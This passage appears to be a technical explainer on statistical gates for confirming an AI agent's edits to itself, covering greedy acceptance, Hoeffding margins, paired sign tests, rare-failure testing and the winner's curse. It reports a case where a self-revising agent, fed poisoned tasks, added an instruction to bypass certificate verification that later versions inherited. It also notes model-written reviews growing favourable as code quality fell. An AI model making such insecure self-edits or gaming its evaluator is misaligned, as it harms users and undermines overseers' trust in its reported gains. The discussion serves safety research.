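# Statistical confirmation of an AI agent's edits to itself: fixed candidates, bounded loss and protected evaluation

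## What has to be confirmed when an agent edits itself?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it: a system prompt with standing instructions, tools the model can call, a memory that carries notes from one task to the next, and code that decides when to call the model and when to stop. Engineers call this software the harness. People used to write and revise it by hand. Some systems now leave part of that work to the agent, which studies its own failures and rewrites its instructions, tools or code. A few also retrain the model's weights.

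A self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds an instruction to its system prompt to run the tests before every submission, it has modified itself, because all later tasks start from the new prompt. A reminder that it writes for one submission and then drops is not a self-modification, because it doesn't carry over to later tasks.

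An agent's change to itself can last without being an improvement. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "self-evolution" for the process of revising and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established. These definitions don't specify what kind of comparison would establish a gain.

### One edit, from proposal to adoption

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent solves grade-school maths problems from the public GSM8K dataset. Only the agent's system prompt changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, another language model suggests one edit to the prompt, which may add, rewrite, delete or merge instructions. The agent then works through 40 problems with the old prompt and with the new one, and a program checks its answers against the known solutions. Under the simplest rule, the new prompt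 is kept if it produces more correct answers than the old one. The next round starts from whichever prompt was kept.

The *incumbent* is the version of the agent now in use, with the old prompt, and the *candidate* is the version with the new prompt. The *proposer* generates candidates, and it need not be the agent itself, or even a machine. *Veritas* (2026) documents 32 rounds of a loop that revises a harness; a model proposed the edits in some rounds and the researchers designed them in the others. The *acceptance gate* is the rule that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. *Veritas* uses a mechanical check to reject malformed edits before any run, then applies an acceptance rule based on how the results changed. The maths agent has the simplest possible gate, which keeps the candidate if the score rose. ZayxShawn calls this greedy acceptance and considers it the near-universal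 practice.

Tasks are also used in two ways, to develop an edit and to confirm it. *Development data* are tasks whose results the proposer may see and use freely, such as the failures that suggested the edit or trial runs made while refining it. A *holdout* is a set of tasks kept from the proposer and used only to confirm a candidate. The 40 maths problems are a rather poor holdout because the same 40 decide every round, so the gate comes to favour prompts that happen to suit them. ZayxShawn therefore set aside another 120 problems, never used in the gate, solely to audit its decisions.

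### A measured gain and a real one

Nobody cares about those 40 problems for their own sake. They are a sample, and the aim is an agent that does better on the whole range of problems it may meet. Write $P$ for the distribution of tasks and $r(a,z)$ for the score of version $a$ on task $z$, between 0 and 1. The *population performance* of a version is its expected score over the whole distribution, while the test yields an average over the $n$ tasks in the sample:

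$$U(a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[r(a,z)], \qquad \hat U(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(a,z_i).$$

For a candidate $c$ and an incumbent $s$, the real gain is $\Delta = U(c)-U(s)$ and the measured gain is $\hat\Delta=\hat U(c)-\hat U(s)$. The greedy gate uses $\hat\Delta$, but the quantity that matters is $\Delta$, which nobody can observe directly. A *false acceptance* is the adoption of a candidate with $\Delta \le 0$, whether the edit does harm or makes no difference.

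The two quantities can easily differ in sign. Suppose that the old and new prompts have the same population performance, and that on 10 of the 40 problems one version gets the answer right and the other gets it wrong. The candidate then has an even chance of winning each of those ten. It wins six or more with probability 386/1024, so the greedy gate would adopt this worthless edit about 38 per cent of the time. The gain would not look trivial either, since six wins to four is a rise of 5 percentage points, and a rise of 10 points or more occurs in 17 per cent of cases.

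Chance affects an edit's measured score through the choice of tasks and through the model, which can answer the same problem differently on a second attempt. A loop that tries many edits and keeps the high scorers will tend to keep edits whose scores were inflated by luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a statistical gate for edits to an agent's skills, describes the edits that are kept as possibly "lucky rather than better".

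*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a good example of a holdout working as intended. The agent practises at night and writes edits to fix the failures it finds. On several nights, the number of completed tasks rose in its own tests, but never by more than two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in an average). When the agent asked for a confirmation run on reserved tasks, the rise did not reappear, and it withdrew the edit, concluding that it had fitted the edit to the tasks used for tuning. On the one night that produced a lasting edit, the evidence was stronger from the start. Five tests clearly favoured the edit, some of them on tasks the agent had not used before.

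An agent may also have its own measure of success, which can differ from both the sample average and the population performance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes population risk (expected loss over the distribution, where lower is better), empirical risk (average loss on a sample) and the utility by which the agent chooses its edits. That utility may combine validation results with the amount of computing used or other concerns, so an edit can be rational by the agent's own utility and still worsen its population performance.

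### From proof to benchmark scores

The idea of a program that rewrites itself under a strict gate is older than language models, and in its original form the gate left no room for luck. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program whose initial code includes a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the initial code itself, and a utility function that expresses the goal. It tries out pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof until it proves a *target theorem*, which has the form

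$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) \;>\; u(\text{leave the code as it is}).$$

The machine changes its code only after proving that the change has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If the code stays as it is, the search continues, so the utility of that option already includes any better rewrites the searcher might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore preferable to waiting for any alternative, which is why Schmidhuber could call it globally optimal, given the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent.

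This design can handle uncertainty, because the utility is an expectation and the axioms may describe the environment by probabilities. The difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because of the incompleteness that Gödel found in formal systems or because it lacks time and memory. The maths agent would need axioms from which one could deduce how a large neural network responds to a reworded sentence, across all the problems it might meet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, regard such proofs as impossible in practice for most changes. They give the example of a new testing tool, which sounds like an obvious benefit to a coding agent but may confuse it.

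The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite its own code and tests the changes on benchmarks instead of requiring a proof that they help. It starts with one simple coding agent, built on a model whose weights stay fixed, and stores that agent's descendants in an archive. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive. A new feature is proposed based on the parent's logs from failed tasks, and the parent writes that feature into its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. If it still functions, it attempts 50 more. Children that solve over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive go on to a set of 200. Over the run, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

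This is looser than keeping an edit only if the score rose. The archive keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent, so that a weak version can lead to better ones. High scorers become parents more often, and the highest scorer counts as the result of the run.

The final agent is unlikely to be a product of luck. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages and was not used during the agent's evolution. It solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the initial agent.

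The evidence that any single edit helps is much weaker. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the public logs to compare parents with their children on the tasks both had attempted. In the main SWE-bench run, the average edit raised the score by 1.1 percentage points, and a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 while breaking about 6. An estimate from a companion run suggests that re-running an unchanged agent could move the score by around 3.3 points. Rong He then simulated the process with edits whose true effects varied but averaged zero. Selecting among them produced a median best score of 51 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent observed.

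The simulation took its parameters from the same logs, so it shows that selection among such edits would be enough to explain the rise, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The result is also compatible with real progress, because some of the simulated edits are better than others and selection can find them. But a rising best score is poor evidence that the latest edit helped, and a gate has to accept or reject that edit.

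A statistical test gives stronger evidence than a bare score but less certainty than a proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires such a test instead of a proof, so the candidate replaces the incumbent only if the test certifies an improvement. The basic guarantee is that if the candidate's population performance is no better than the incumbent's, the gate will adopt it with probability at most $\delta$, which the designer sets in advance, for example at 5 per cent.

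This claim is weaker than the target theorem in almost every respect. It tolerates error, and it concerns one declared score on one distribution of tasks, whereas the Gödel machine's utility covered the machine's whole future. It also compares the candidate only with the incumbent, not with edits the proposer might suggest later. A rejection proves little, since a useful edit with a small effect can fail for lack of data. As Wu and colleagues point out, a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, so the bound is useful only if the gate still accepts real improvements without using excessive resources. In exchange for the weaker claim, the test needs only tasks and scores, not a theory of how the model works.

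### Better, rightly measured, and safe

When an edit passes such a test, the statistical guarantee is only that the candidate is better on the declared score. It doesn't cover whether the score is the right one or whether the candidate is safe to run. People readily describe the agent as "improved" at this point, which conflates the three questions.

The maths agent's declared score is the share of problems whose final answer matches the known solution. A new prompt might raise that share by making the agent print only a number, with no working. The gain would be real and repeatable, but it would not help a pupil who wanted an explanation. Pu and colleagues cite a case from software in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the quality of the code declined. Adding held-out tasks does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong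 quantity. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their own acceptance rule has this limit. The certificate covers only what the evaluator measures, unless separate evidence from executable checks or independent human assessment bounds the gap between the evaluator's loss and the loss that matters.

An edit can make an agent less safe without lowering a sensible score, such as a count of finished tasks. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both another agent and its own procedure for making revisions. The benchmark contained poisoned tasks that used self-signed certificates, which ordinary security checks reject. The revising agent responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification on secure web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out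 tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-modification in their own design could amplify the omission from one generation to the next. They treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient. A designer can declare a safety score and test that too, but the guarantee then covers only what that score measures. Conversely, a sandbox may contain all the damage a new prompt could do without showing whether the agent has become better at maths.

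The guarantee is narrow, and it also depends on three conditions. The system must fix the candidate before the test data are revealed, so that the data cannot have influenced it. The loss must be bounded, as it is when each answer is marked 0 or 1, so that a few rare tasks missing from the sample cannot outweigh everything in it. The evaluation must be protected, so that the agent cannot read or change the holdout, the scorer, the decision rule or the error records.

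## What does the guarantee say, and why must the loss be bounded?

The guarantee for one candidate is a PAC-style statement, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to a margin around the measured result, and "probably" to the chance, at least $1-\delta$, that the true value lies within that margin. The usual form is in terms of loss. If $r$ is an agent's score on a task, its loss is $\ell = 1-r$, so the maths agent loses 0 on a problem it solves and 1 on a problem it fails. Let $L(c)$ be the candidate's expected loss over the whole distribution of tasks, and $\hat L(c)$ its average loss on $n$ test tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

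$$L(c) \;\le\; \hat L(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.039. If the agent fails 300 of the 1,000 tasks, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 33.9 per cent.

### Deriving the margin

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved the inequality behind this formula. As stated in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, it applies to independent random variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, each of which always stays between known limits $a_i$ and $b_i$. Their sum $S_n$ exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability

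$$\Pr\big(S_n-\mathbb{E}[S_n]\ge t\big)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $t$ and the widths of the ranges, not on the shape of the distribution, so nobody has to know how hard the tasks are or how the failures cluster.

The danger for a gate is a measured loss that is too low, so take $X_i=-\ell_i$. The sum then exceeds its expectation exactly when the total measured loss falls short of its own. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so every width is 1 and the squared widths add up to $n$. A shortfall of $\varepsilon$ per task is a total of $t=n\varepsilon$, which gives

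$$\Pr\big(L(c)-\hat L(c)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields the margin $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

The proof of the inequality is short, and boundedness enters it at a single step. Write $D_i=L(c)-\ell_i$ for the shortfall on task $i$. For any $\lambda>0$, the average shortfall reaches $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum D_i}$ reaches $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

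$$\Pr\big(L(c)-\hat L(c)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\sum D_i}\big]\;=\;e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda D_i}\big],$$

where the last equality holds because the tasks are independent. Now the range comes in. A result known as Hoeffding's lemma caps each factor at $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ when the loss has a range of width 1. The whole bound becomes $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$, and the best choice, $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, turns it into $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Without a known range, the lemma gives no cap and the argument stops there.

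Under this formula, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, but raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent widens the margin by only about half for the same number of tasks.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter result than the square-root formula. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) compares the two on a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90 per cent confidence, its true error rate is between 26 and 50 per cent by the square-root formula, and between 30 and 47 per cent by the exact calculation.

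### What the probability ranges over

The probability in this guarantee comes entirely from the test, because the candidate is fixed and has one true loss. The test draws a random sample of tasks, and the probability that the candidate's measured loss falls below its true loss by more than the margin is at most $\delta$. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count any randomness in the evaluation as part of the draw, so the same reasoning covers a model that answers differently on a second attempt.

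An edit that passes a test at the 5 per cent level can have less than a 95 per cent chance of helping, because the 5 per cent limits only how often worthless edits pass. Suppose a proposer suggests 1,000 edits, of which 900 are worthless, and the gate adopts 5 per cent of the worthless edits and 80 per cent of the useful ones. It then adopts 45 worthless edits and 80 useful ones, so more than a third of the adopted edits do nothing, even though the 5 per cent limit held for every test. That share depends on how good the proposer is, and the guarantee doesn't rest on any assumption about that.

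The number $n$ is the count of independent draws, and what qualifies as a draw depends on the claim. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. If an agent lowers its own learning rate and retrains, fresh test examples can show that the resulting model is better, but not that the lower learning rate would produce a better model next time. Testing that claim requires repeating the training under both settings, and each pair of training runs is one observation, however many examples the models then answer. Wu and colleagues also note that random draws from a fixed pool of test items support claims only about that pool.

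Langford calls the independence of the examples the only unverifiable assumption in his model. He concedes that even his weather example doesn't fully satisfy it, since neighbouring days resemble each other. Agent benchmarks have the same weakness. Ten paraphrases of each of 100 maths problems make 1,000 tasks, but an agent that fails one paraphrase will probably fail the other nine, so the 1,000 tasks may provide little more information than 100 would.

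The derivation uses nothing about the candidate except its losses, which are $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore the same for a prompt with one altered word as for a network with billions of retrained weights. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier and a verifier then draws fresh examples. The only requirement is that the learner commits without knowing those examples.

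Complexity matters when the same data serve both to choose the candidate and to judge it, because a large set of possible candidates probably includes some that fit the sample by luck. Langford's formula for that case replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $P(c)$ is a weight that the learner assigns to each possible candidate before seeing the data. The weights may add up to at most 1, so a learner who wants to keep many options open has to give most of them a small weight and pay with a wider margin. If the always-dry forecaster had a weight of 0.1, its interval would widen from 26–50 to 22–54 per cent. A single candidate fixed in advance can have the full weight of 1, and since $\ln 1=0$, the extra term vanishes.

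### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

An acceptance gate has to establish that the candidate beats the incumbent, and a bound on the candidate's own loss doesn't settle that. The natural measurement is the *paired difference*, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same task:

$$X_i=r(c,z_i)-r(s,z_i).$$

It lies between $-1$ and $1$, and its expected value is the real gain $\Delta$. The range now has width 2, so the squared widths add up to $4n$, and the measured gain exceeds the real one by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Setting this equal to the permitted error $\alpha$ gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

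$$\Delta\;\ge\;\hat\Delta-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

The gate adopts the candidate if the right-hand side is above zero, that is, if the measured gain is larger than the margin. The designer must choose $n$ before the test starts, because a test that may stop early needs a different bound.

The following margins, in percentage points, hold at 95 per cent confidence.

| Test tasks | Margin for one version's loss | Margin for a paired gain |
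|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.4 | 38.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2,400 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A measured gain of 5 points fails the test on 1,000 tasks but passes with about 2,400. On the 40 maths problems of the greedy gate, the candidate would have to win at least 16 more than it lost.

Even 2,400 tasks are too few to rely on. If the real gain is exactly 5 points, the measured gain will land below 5 about half the time, and the gate will then reject a useful edit. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for this test to accept a real gain $\Delta$ with probability at least $1-\beta$:

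$$n>\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

This comes to about 7,200 tasks for a real gain of 5 points, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of acceptance. For claims about a training procedure, each observation is a pair of training runs. With five pairs, the margin is 109 points, so no result could pass.

These figures are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it must hold even if one version succeeds exactly on the tasks that the other fails. Testing the two versions on separate samples of 1,000 tasks each would give a margin of 5.5 points by the same inequality, smaller than the paired 7.7. Yet pairing should help, since two versions of the same agent usually agree on most tasks.

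The exact paired sign test takes advantage of that agreement. It works for tasks with a pass or fail result, and it ignores every task on which the versions agree, because such a task says nothing about which is better. Let $W$ be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, and $M$ the number on which the two disagree. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the wins are at best like heads in $M$ tosses of a fair coin. The test computes

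$$p=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(M,\tfrac12)\ge W\big)$$

and adopts the candidate if $p\le\alpha$. With 60 wins and 40 losses, $p$ is about 0.028, which passes at the 5 per cent level. If those 100 disagreements came from 1,000 tasks, the measured gain was only 2 points, far below the 7.7 that the general formula demands.

A candidate still has difficulty passing when the sample is small. With ten disagreements, it needs nine wins. The typical Darwin Gödel Machine edit in Rong He's analysis, with about 7 repairs and 6 breakages, would have a $p$ of 0.5.

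How large a gain the sign test can detect depends on how often the versions disagree. Sun and colleagues use the test in a gate that also computes a lower bound on the size of the gain, with half of the permitted error for each calculation. For a comparison with total error $\delta$ and a disagreement rate $d$, they put the smallest gain that the gate reliably detects in large samples at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

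With 1,000 tasks and $\delta=0.05$, that is 2.7 points if the versions disagree on 10% of the tasks, and 5.4 points if they disagree on 40%. A narrow edit that fixes a few failures and changes nothing else is therefore easier to confirm than a broad rewrite with the same net gain.

### Losses without a useful limit

Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers works perfectly except on one task in 10,000, when it destroys something worth 1,000,000. Its expected loss is 100 per task. A test of 1,000 tasks has a probability of $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent, of missing the flaw, in which case the measured average loss is zero. If the incumbent loses 1 on every task, a gate that compared the two averages would replace it with a version whose expected loss is 100 times higher.

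This loss is technically bounded, since it never exceeds 1,000,000, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies. But the margin grows in proportion to the range, from 0.039 to about 38,700. The resulting upper bound of 38,700 on the expected loss is correct but too large to be useful.

If the loss has no known upper limit, no formula based only on the sample can give a valid finite margin. For any number of tests, a flaw can be so rare that all of them miss it with probability greater than $\delta$. When they miss it, the measured loss is zero, but the true mean can be arbitrarily large because there is no limit on the loss the flaw can cause. Any finite margin could therefore fail more often than the guarantee allows.

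Rescaling doesn't change this. Dividing a loss between 0 and 1,000,000 by 1,000,000 gives a loss between 0 and 1, for which the margin is again 0.039. The division preserves the order of the averages and the sign of every gain, so the certificate still applies to the original question. But a margin of 0.039 on the new scale is 38,700 on the old one. The destructive agent's expected loss is now 0.0001, which is too small to detect with a margin of 0.039.

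Clipping, by contrast, changes the quantity being tested. It replaces any result beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Suppose an edit saves one minute on 99 tasks in 100 and adds 1,000 minutes to the hundredth. On average, it adds about 9 minutes per task. If the evaluator clips every difference to between $-1$ and $1$ minute, the average becomes a gain of 0.98 minutes, and a fairly small test will confirm it. That confirmation is statistically sound, but only for the clipped difference. Wu and colleagues therefore require that a certificate for a transformed difference be described as such, since it doesn't automatically apply to the raw score.

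Clipping large gains can only lower the average, so if the clipped average is above zero, the true average is too. Clipping large losses raises the average, so a clipped average above zero no longer guarantees that the true one is. Pass-or-fail marking often clips losses in this way, because it counts a wrong answer and a deleted database each as one failure.

Limiting the real consequences avoids the problem. If the software stops every run after an hour, both in the test and in normal use, no run can waste more than an hour of computing time. A limit applied only to the test's scoring does not prevent a run from wasting more.

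Other assumptions can replace the fixed range, because the proof used the range only to cap $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_i}]$. For example, we can assume that large deviations are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, meaning that this expectation never exceeds $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for a known $\sigma$. Statisticians call such variables sub-Gaussian. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a margin of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. Losses between 0 and 1 satisfy the assumption with $\sigma=\tfrac12$, which gives the original formula.

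A known variance is a weaker assumption that also suffices. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin of $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For the destructive agent, $\sigma$ is about 10,000, so the margin on 1,000 tasks is about 1,400, much smaller than 38,700. Hoeffding's paper also covers variables bounded on only one side, and some of its bounds use the mean and variance.

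However, the variance has to be known from elsewhere, because in the 90 per cent of tests that miss the flaw, every measured loss is zero and so is the measured variance. Seldin (2025) covers an "empirical Bernstein" bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. This bound uses the variance measured in the sample and can give a much smaller margin when most tasks come out alike, but it keeps a term that grows with the range of possible losses, to allow for extremes missing from the sample. All of these methods need some outside knowledge about the worst cases, which is hard to get for a newly edited agent.

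### Rare disasters

We can avoid having to estimate how bad a disaster would be by recording only whether one occurred. Each test then scores 1 if a disaster occurs and 0 otherwise, so the loss is bounded. The remaining question is how low a failure rate we can establish from a series of tests with no disasters.

If the failure rate is $q$, then $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 300 tests would all pass just under 5 per cent of the time. So 300 tests without a failure bound the rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and they cannot support a tighter bound at that confidence. In general, the bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, or roughly $3/n$ at 95 per cent. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and establishing one below one in a million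 takes about 3 million.

This is much better than the square-root margin, which gives 7 per cent for 300 clean tests. Many people use a shortcut that understates the uncertainty. They estimate it from the spread of the observed results, assume a normal distribution and report two standard errors. Langford points out that after a perfect test this method gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that failure was impossible.

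Comparing two versions gives even less evidence. Suppose the incumbent causes a disaster on one task in 10,000 and the candidate on two. In about three quarters of 1,000-task tests, neither version causes a disaster. The versions then never disagree, so the sign test returns $p=1$ and gives no grounds for adopting the candidate. But a gate that tests ordinary performance may well adopt it, and the doubled rate of disasters will go unnoticed.

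Engineers encountered this limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have a failure probability of only $10^{-9}$ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about $10^{10}$ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that even at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the figure for critical airliner systems, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years.

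Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior beliefs on the evidence. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees a program run for $t$ hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another $t$. Even odds of another $10^9$ hours therefore require $10^9$ hours of observation without failure. If the observer starts with more confidence, most of the conclusion comes from that starting belief. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only by believing roughly that before the test.

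The difficulty remains even if faults are repaired as they appear. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer one and improves reliability less. In testing one command and control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 units of running time took 22 times that long, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except running the repaired program for a long time. They cite evidence that reliability in some large systems eventually levels off, with a further fix as likely to reduce it as to increase it. The same problems arise for an agent that edits itself after each failure.

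Cheaper computing has lowered the failure rates that testing can establish, but there is still a limit. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also explain that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and they reject the claim, often attributed to them, that no test can establish a failure rate below some fixed number such as one in 10,000.

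Their 1993 paper recommends designing systems so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate in the software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time, a safety analysis could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For the agent with access to the company's servers, the counterpart would be a permission system outside the agent that blocks the destructive command.

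## Why must the candidate be fixed before the test data are seen?

Suppose a candidate contains a table of answers to the 1,000 tasks in its test and fails every other task. Its measured loss is 0 and its true loss is close to 1, but at 95 per cent confidence the bound allows a gap of only 0.039 between them. The bound fails because the proposer used the test tasks to build the candidate, even though the losses still lie between 0 and 1 and the tasks are still a random sample.

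### The step that fails

In the proof, $D_i=L(c)-\ell_i$ is the amount by which the loss on task $i$ falls short of the candidate's true loss. Each shortfall has mean zero because $L(c)$ is defined as the expected loss on a randomly drawn task, and Hoeffding's lemma requires this to bound $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D_i}]$. The shortfalls are also independent, which the proof uses to write the expectation of the product of the $e^{\lambda D_i}$ as the product of their expectations.

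Both properties hold when $c$ is a constant. If the proposer has seen the tasks, the candidate is a function of them, $C(z_1,\dots,z_n)$, and the shortfall on task $i$ becomes

$$D_i = L\big(C(z_1,\dots,z_n)\big)-\ell\big(C(z_1,\dots,z_n),\,z_i\big).$$

If the candidate is chosen using the test data, every task affects every shortfall through that choice. The shortfalls are then no longer independent, even though the tasks are as independent of one another as before. The mean shortfall is also usually above zero, because the proposer favours candidates that do well on these particular tasks. For the table of answers, each shortfall is close to 1.

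### The best of twenty

Choosing among candidates by their test scores is enough to invalidate the bound, even if nobody memorises answers. Suppose twenty candidates each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each attempts its own sample of 100. A single score has a standard deviation of 5 points and is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of twenty such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to solve about 59 per cent of tasks. On 100 new tasks it would average 50 per cent.

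A score of 59 or more out of 100 is significant at the 5 per cent level against a baseline of 50. One candidate named in advance that is no better than the baseline would reach that score 4.4 per cent of the time. With twenty such candidates, at least one would reach it about 60 per cent of the time.

Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner usually owes its score partly to merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) separates the two parts. On a fresh selection set, the best-measured of $K$ candidates overstates its true gain on average by

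$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables, and $h^2$ is the share of the measured variance that comes from real differences. In the example, $h^2$ is zero. If the candidates' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, $h^2$ would be one half and $\sigma$ about 7.1 points. The winner would then be expected to score 13.2 points above the average candidate but to be only 6.6 points more accurate. Picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to find a candidate, but its score on the data used to pick it is poor evidence of its true accuracy.

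*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves that, whatever the shape of the noise, the best of $M$ independent, unbiased scores overstates the winner's value on average by at most $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}\,\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the sum of the noise variances. For the twenty candidates, this bound is 15.4 points. The paper also examines 448 procedures for selecting language models or classifiers. When each candidate had its own test items, the typical bias was three quarters of the bound. Scoring all candidates on shared items was markedly less optimistic for the same item budget, because a hard batch of shared items lowers every score and doesn't help one candidate beat another.

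Using the same tasks for both runs doesn't remove the noise from running a model twice. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) scored unchanged control agents twice on 20 validation tasks. In three runs, the success rate fell from 45 to 40 per cent, from 60 to 45 and from 55 to 30. Someone who had edited the agent between the two passes could easily have blamed the edit for the 25-point drop.

One response is to keep the winning score and correct it. Langford's wider margin does this by accounting for the number of possible candidates. With twenty candidates of equal weight and 100 tasks each, the margin grows from 12.2 to 17.3 points, and it would be far wider for a proposer that can write any prompt. Another correction shrinks each score towards the average. *SAGE* argues against this for candidates tested on shared tasks, because their scores are correlated, which distorts the estimate of how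 much to shrink. Smaller errors in the individual scores also don't guarantee a more accurate ranking.

It is simpler to draw new tasks and test only the winner. The result then doesn't depend on the winner's inflated score on the development data, and the test needs only the ordinary margin for a single candidate.

Even after a sound test, the measured gain of an accepted edit tends to be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a single candidate whose true effect is a loss of $e$, measured with normal noise of standard deviation $e$. The measurement is right on average over all trials, but when it is positive, so that a greedy gate would accept the edit, it is too high by about $1.53e$ on average. A prompt that lowers the score by 2 points would then seem to raise it by about 1. Fixing the candidate allows the designer to limit how often the gate accepts such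 an edit, but it doesn't make the passing score a fair estimate of the gain.

### What may influence the candidate

The proposer may use anything that happened before the test, provided the test data are independent of it. Let $\mathcal{G}$ stand for that history, including earlier tasks, failed edits, scores and the proposer's notes. Once we take the history as given, the candidate is a definite object, and it either improves on the incumbent or does not. If the new tasks are independent of $\mathcal{G}$, the derivation applies to this candidate as it would to any constant. A valid test then accepts it with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever its real gain $\Delta$ is zero or negative. Wu and colleagues average this over all possible histories:

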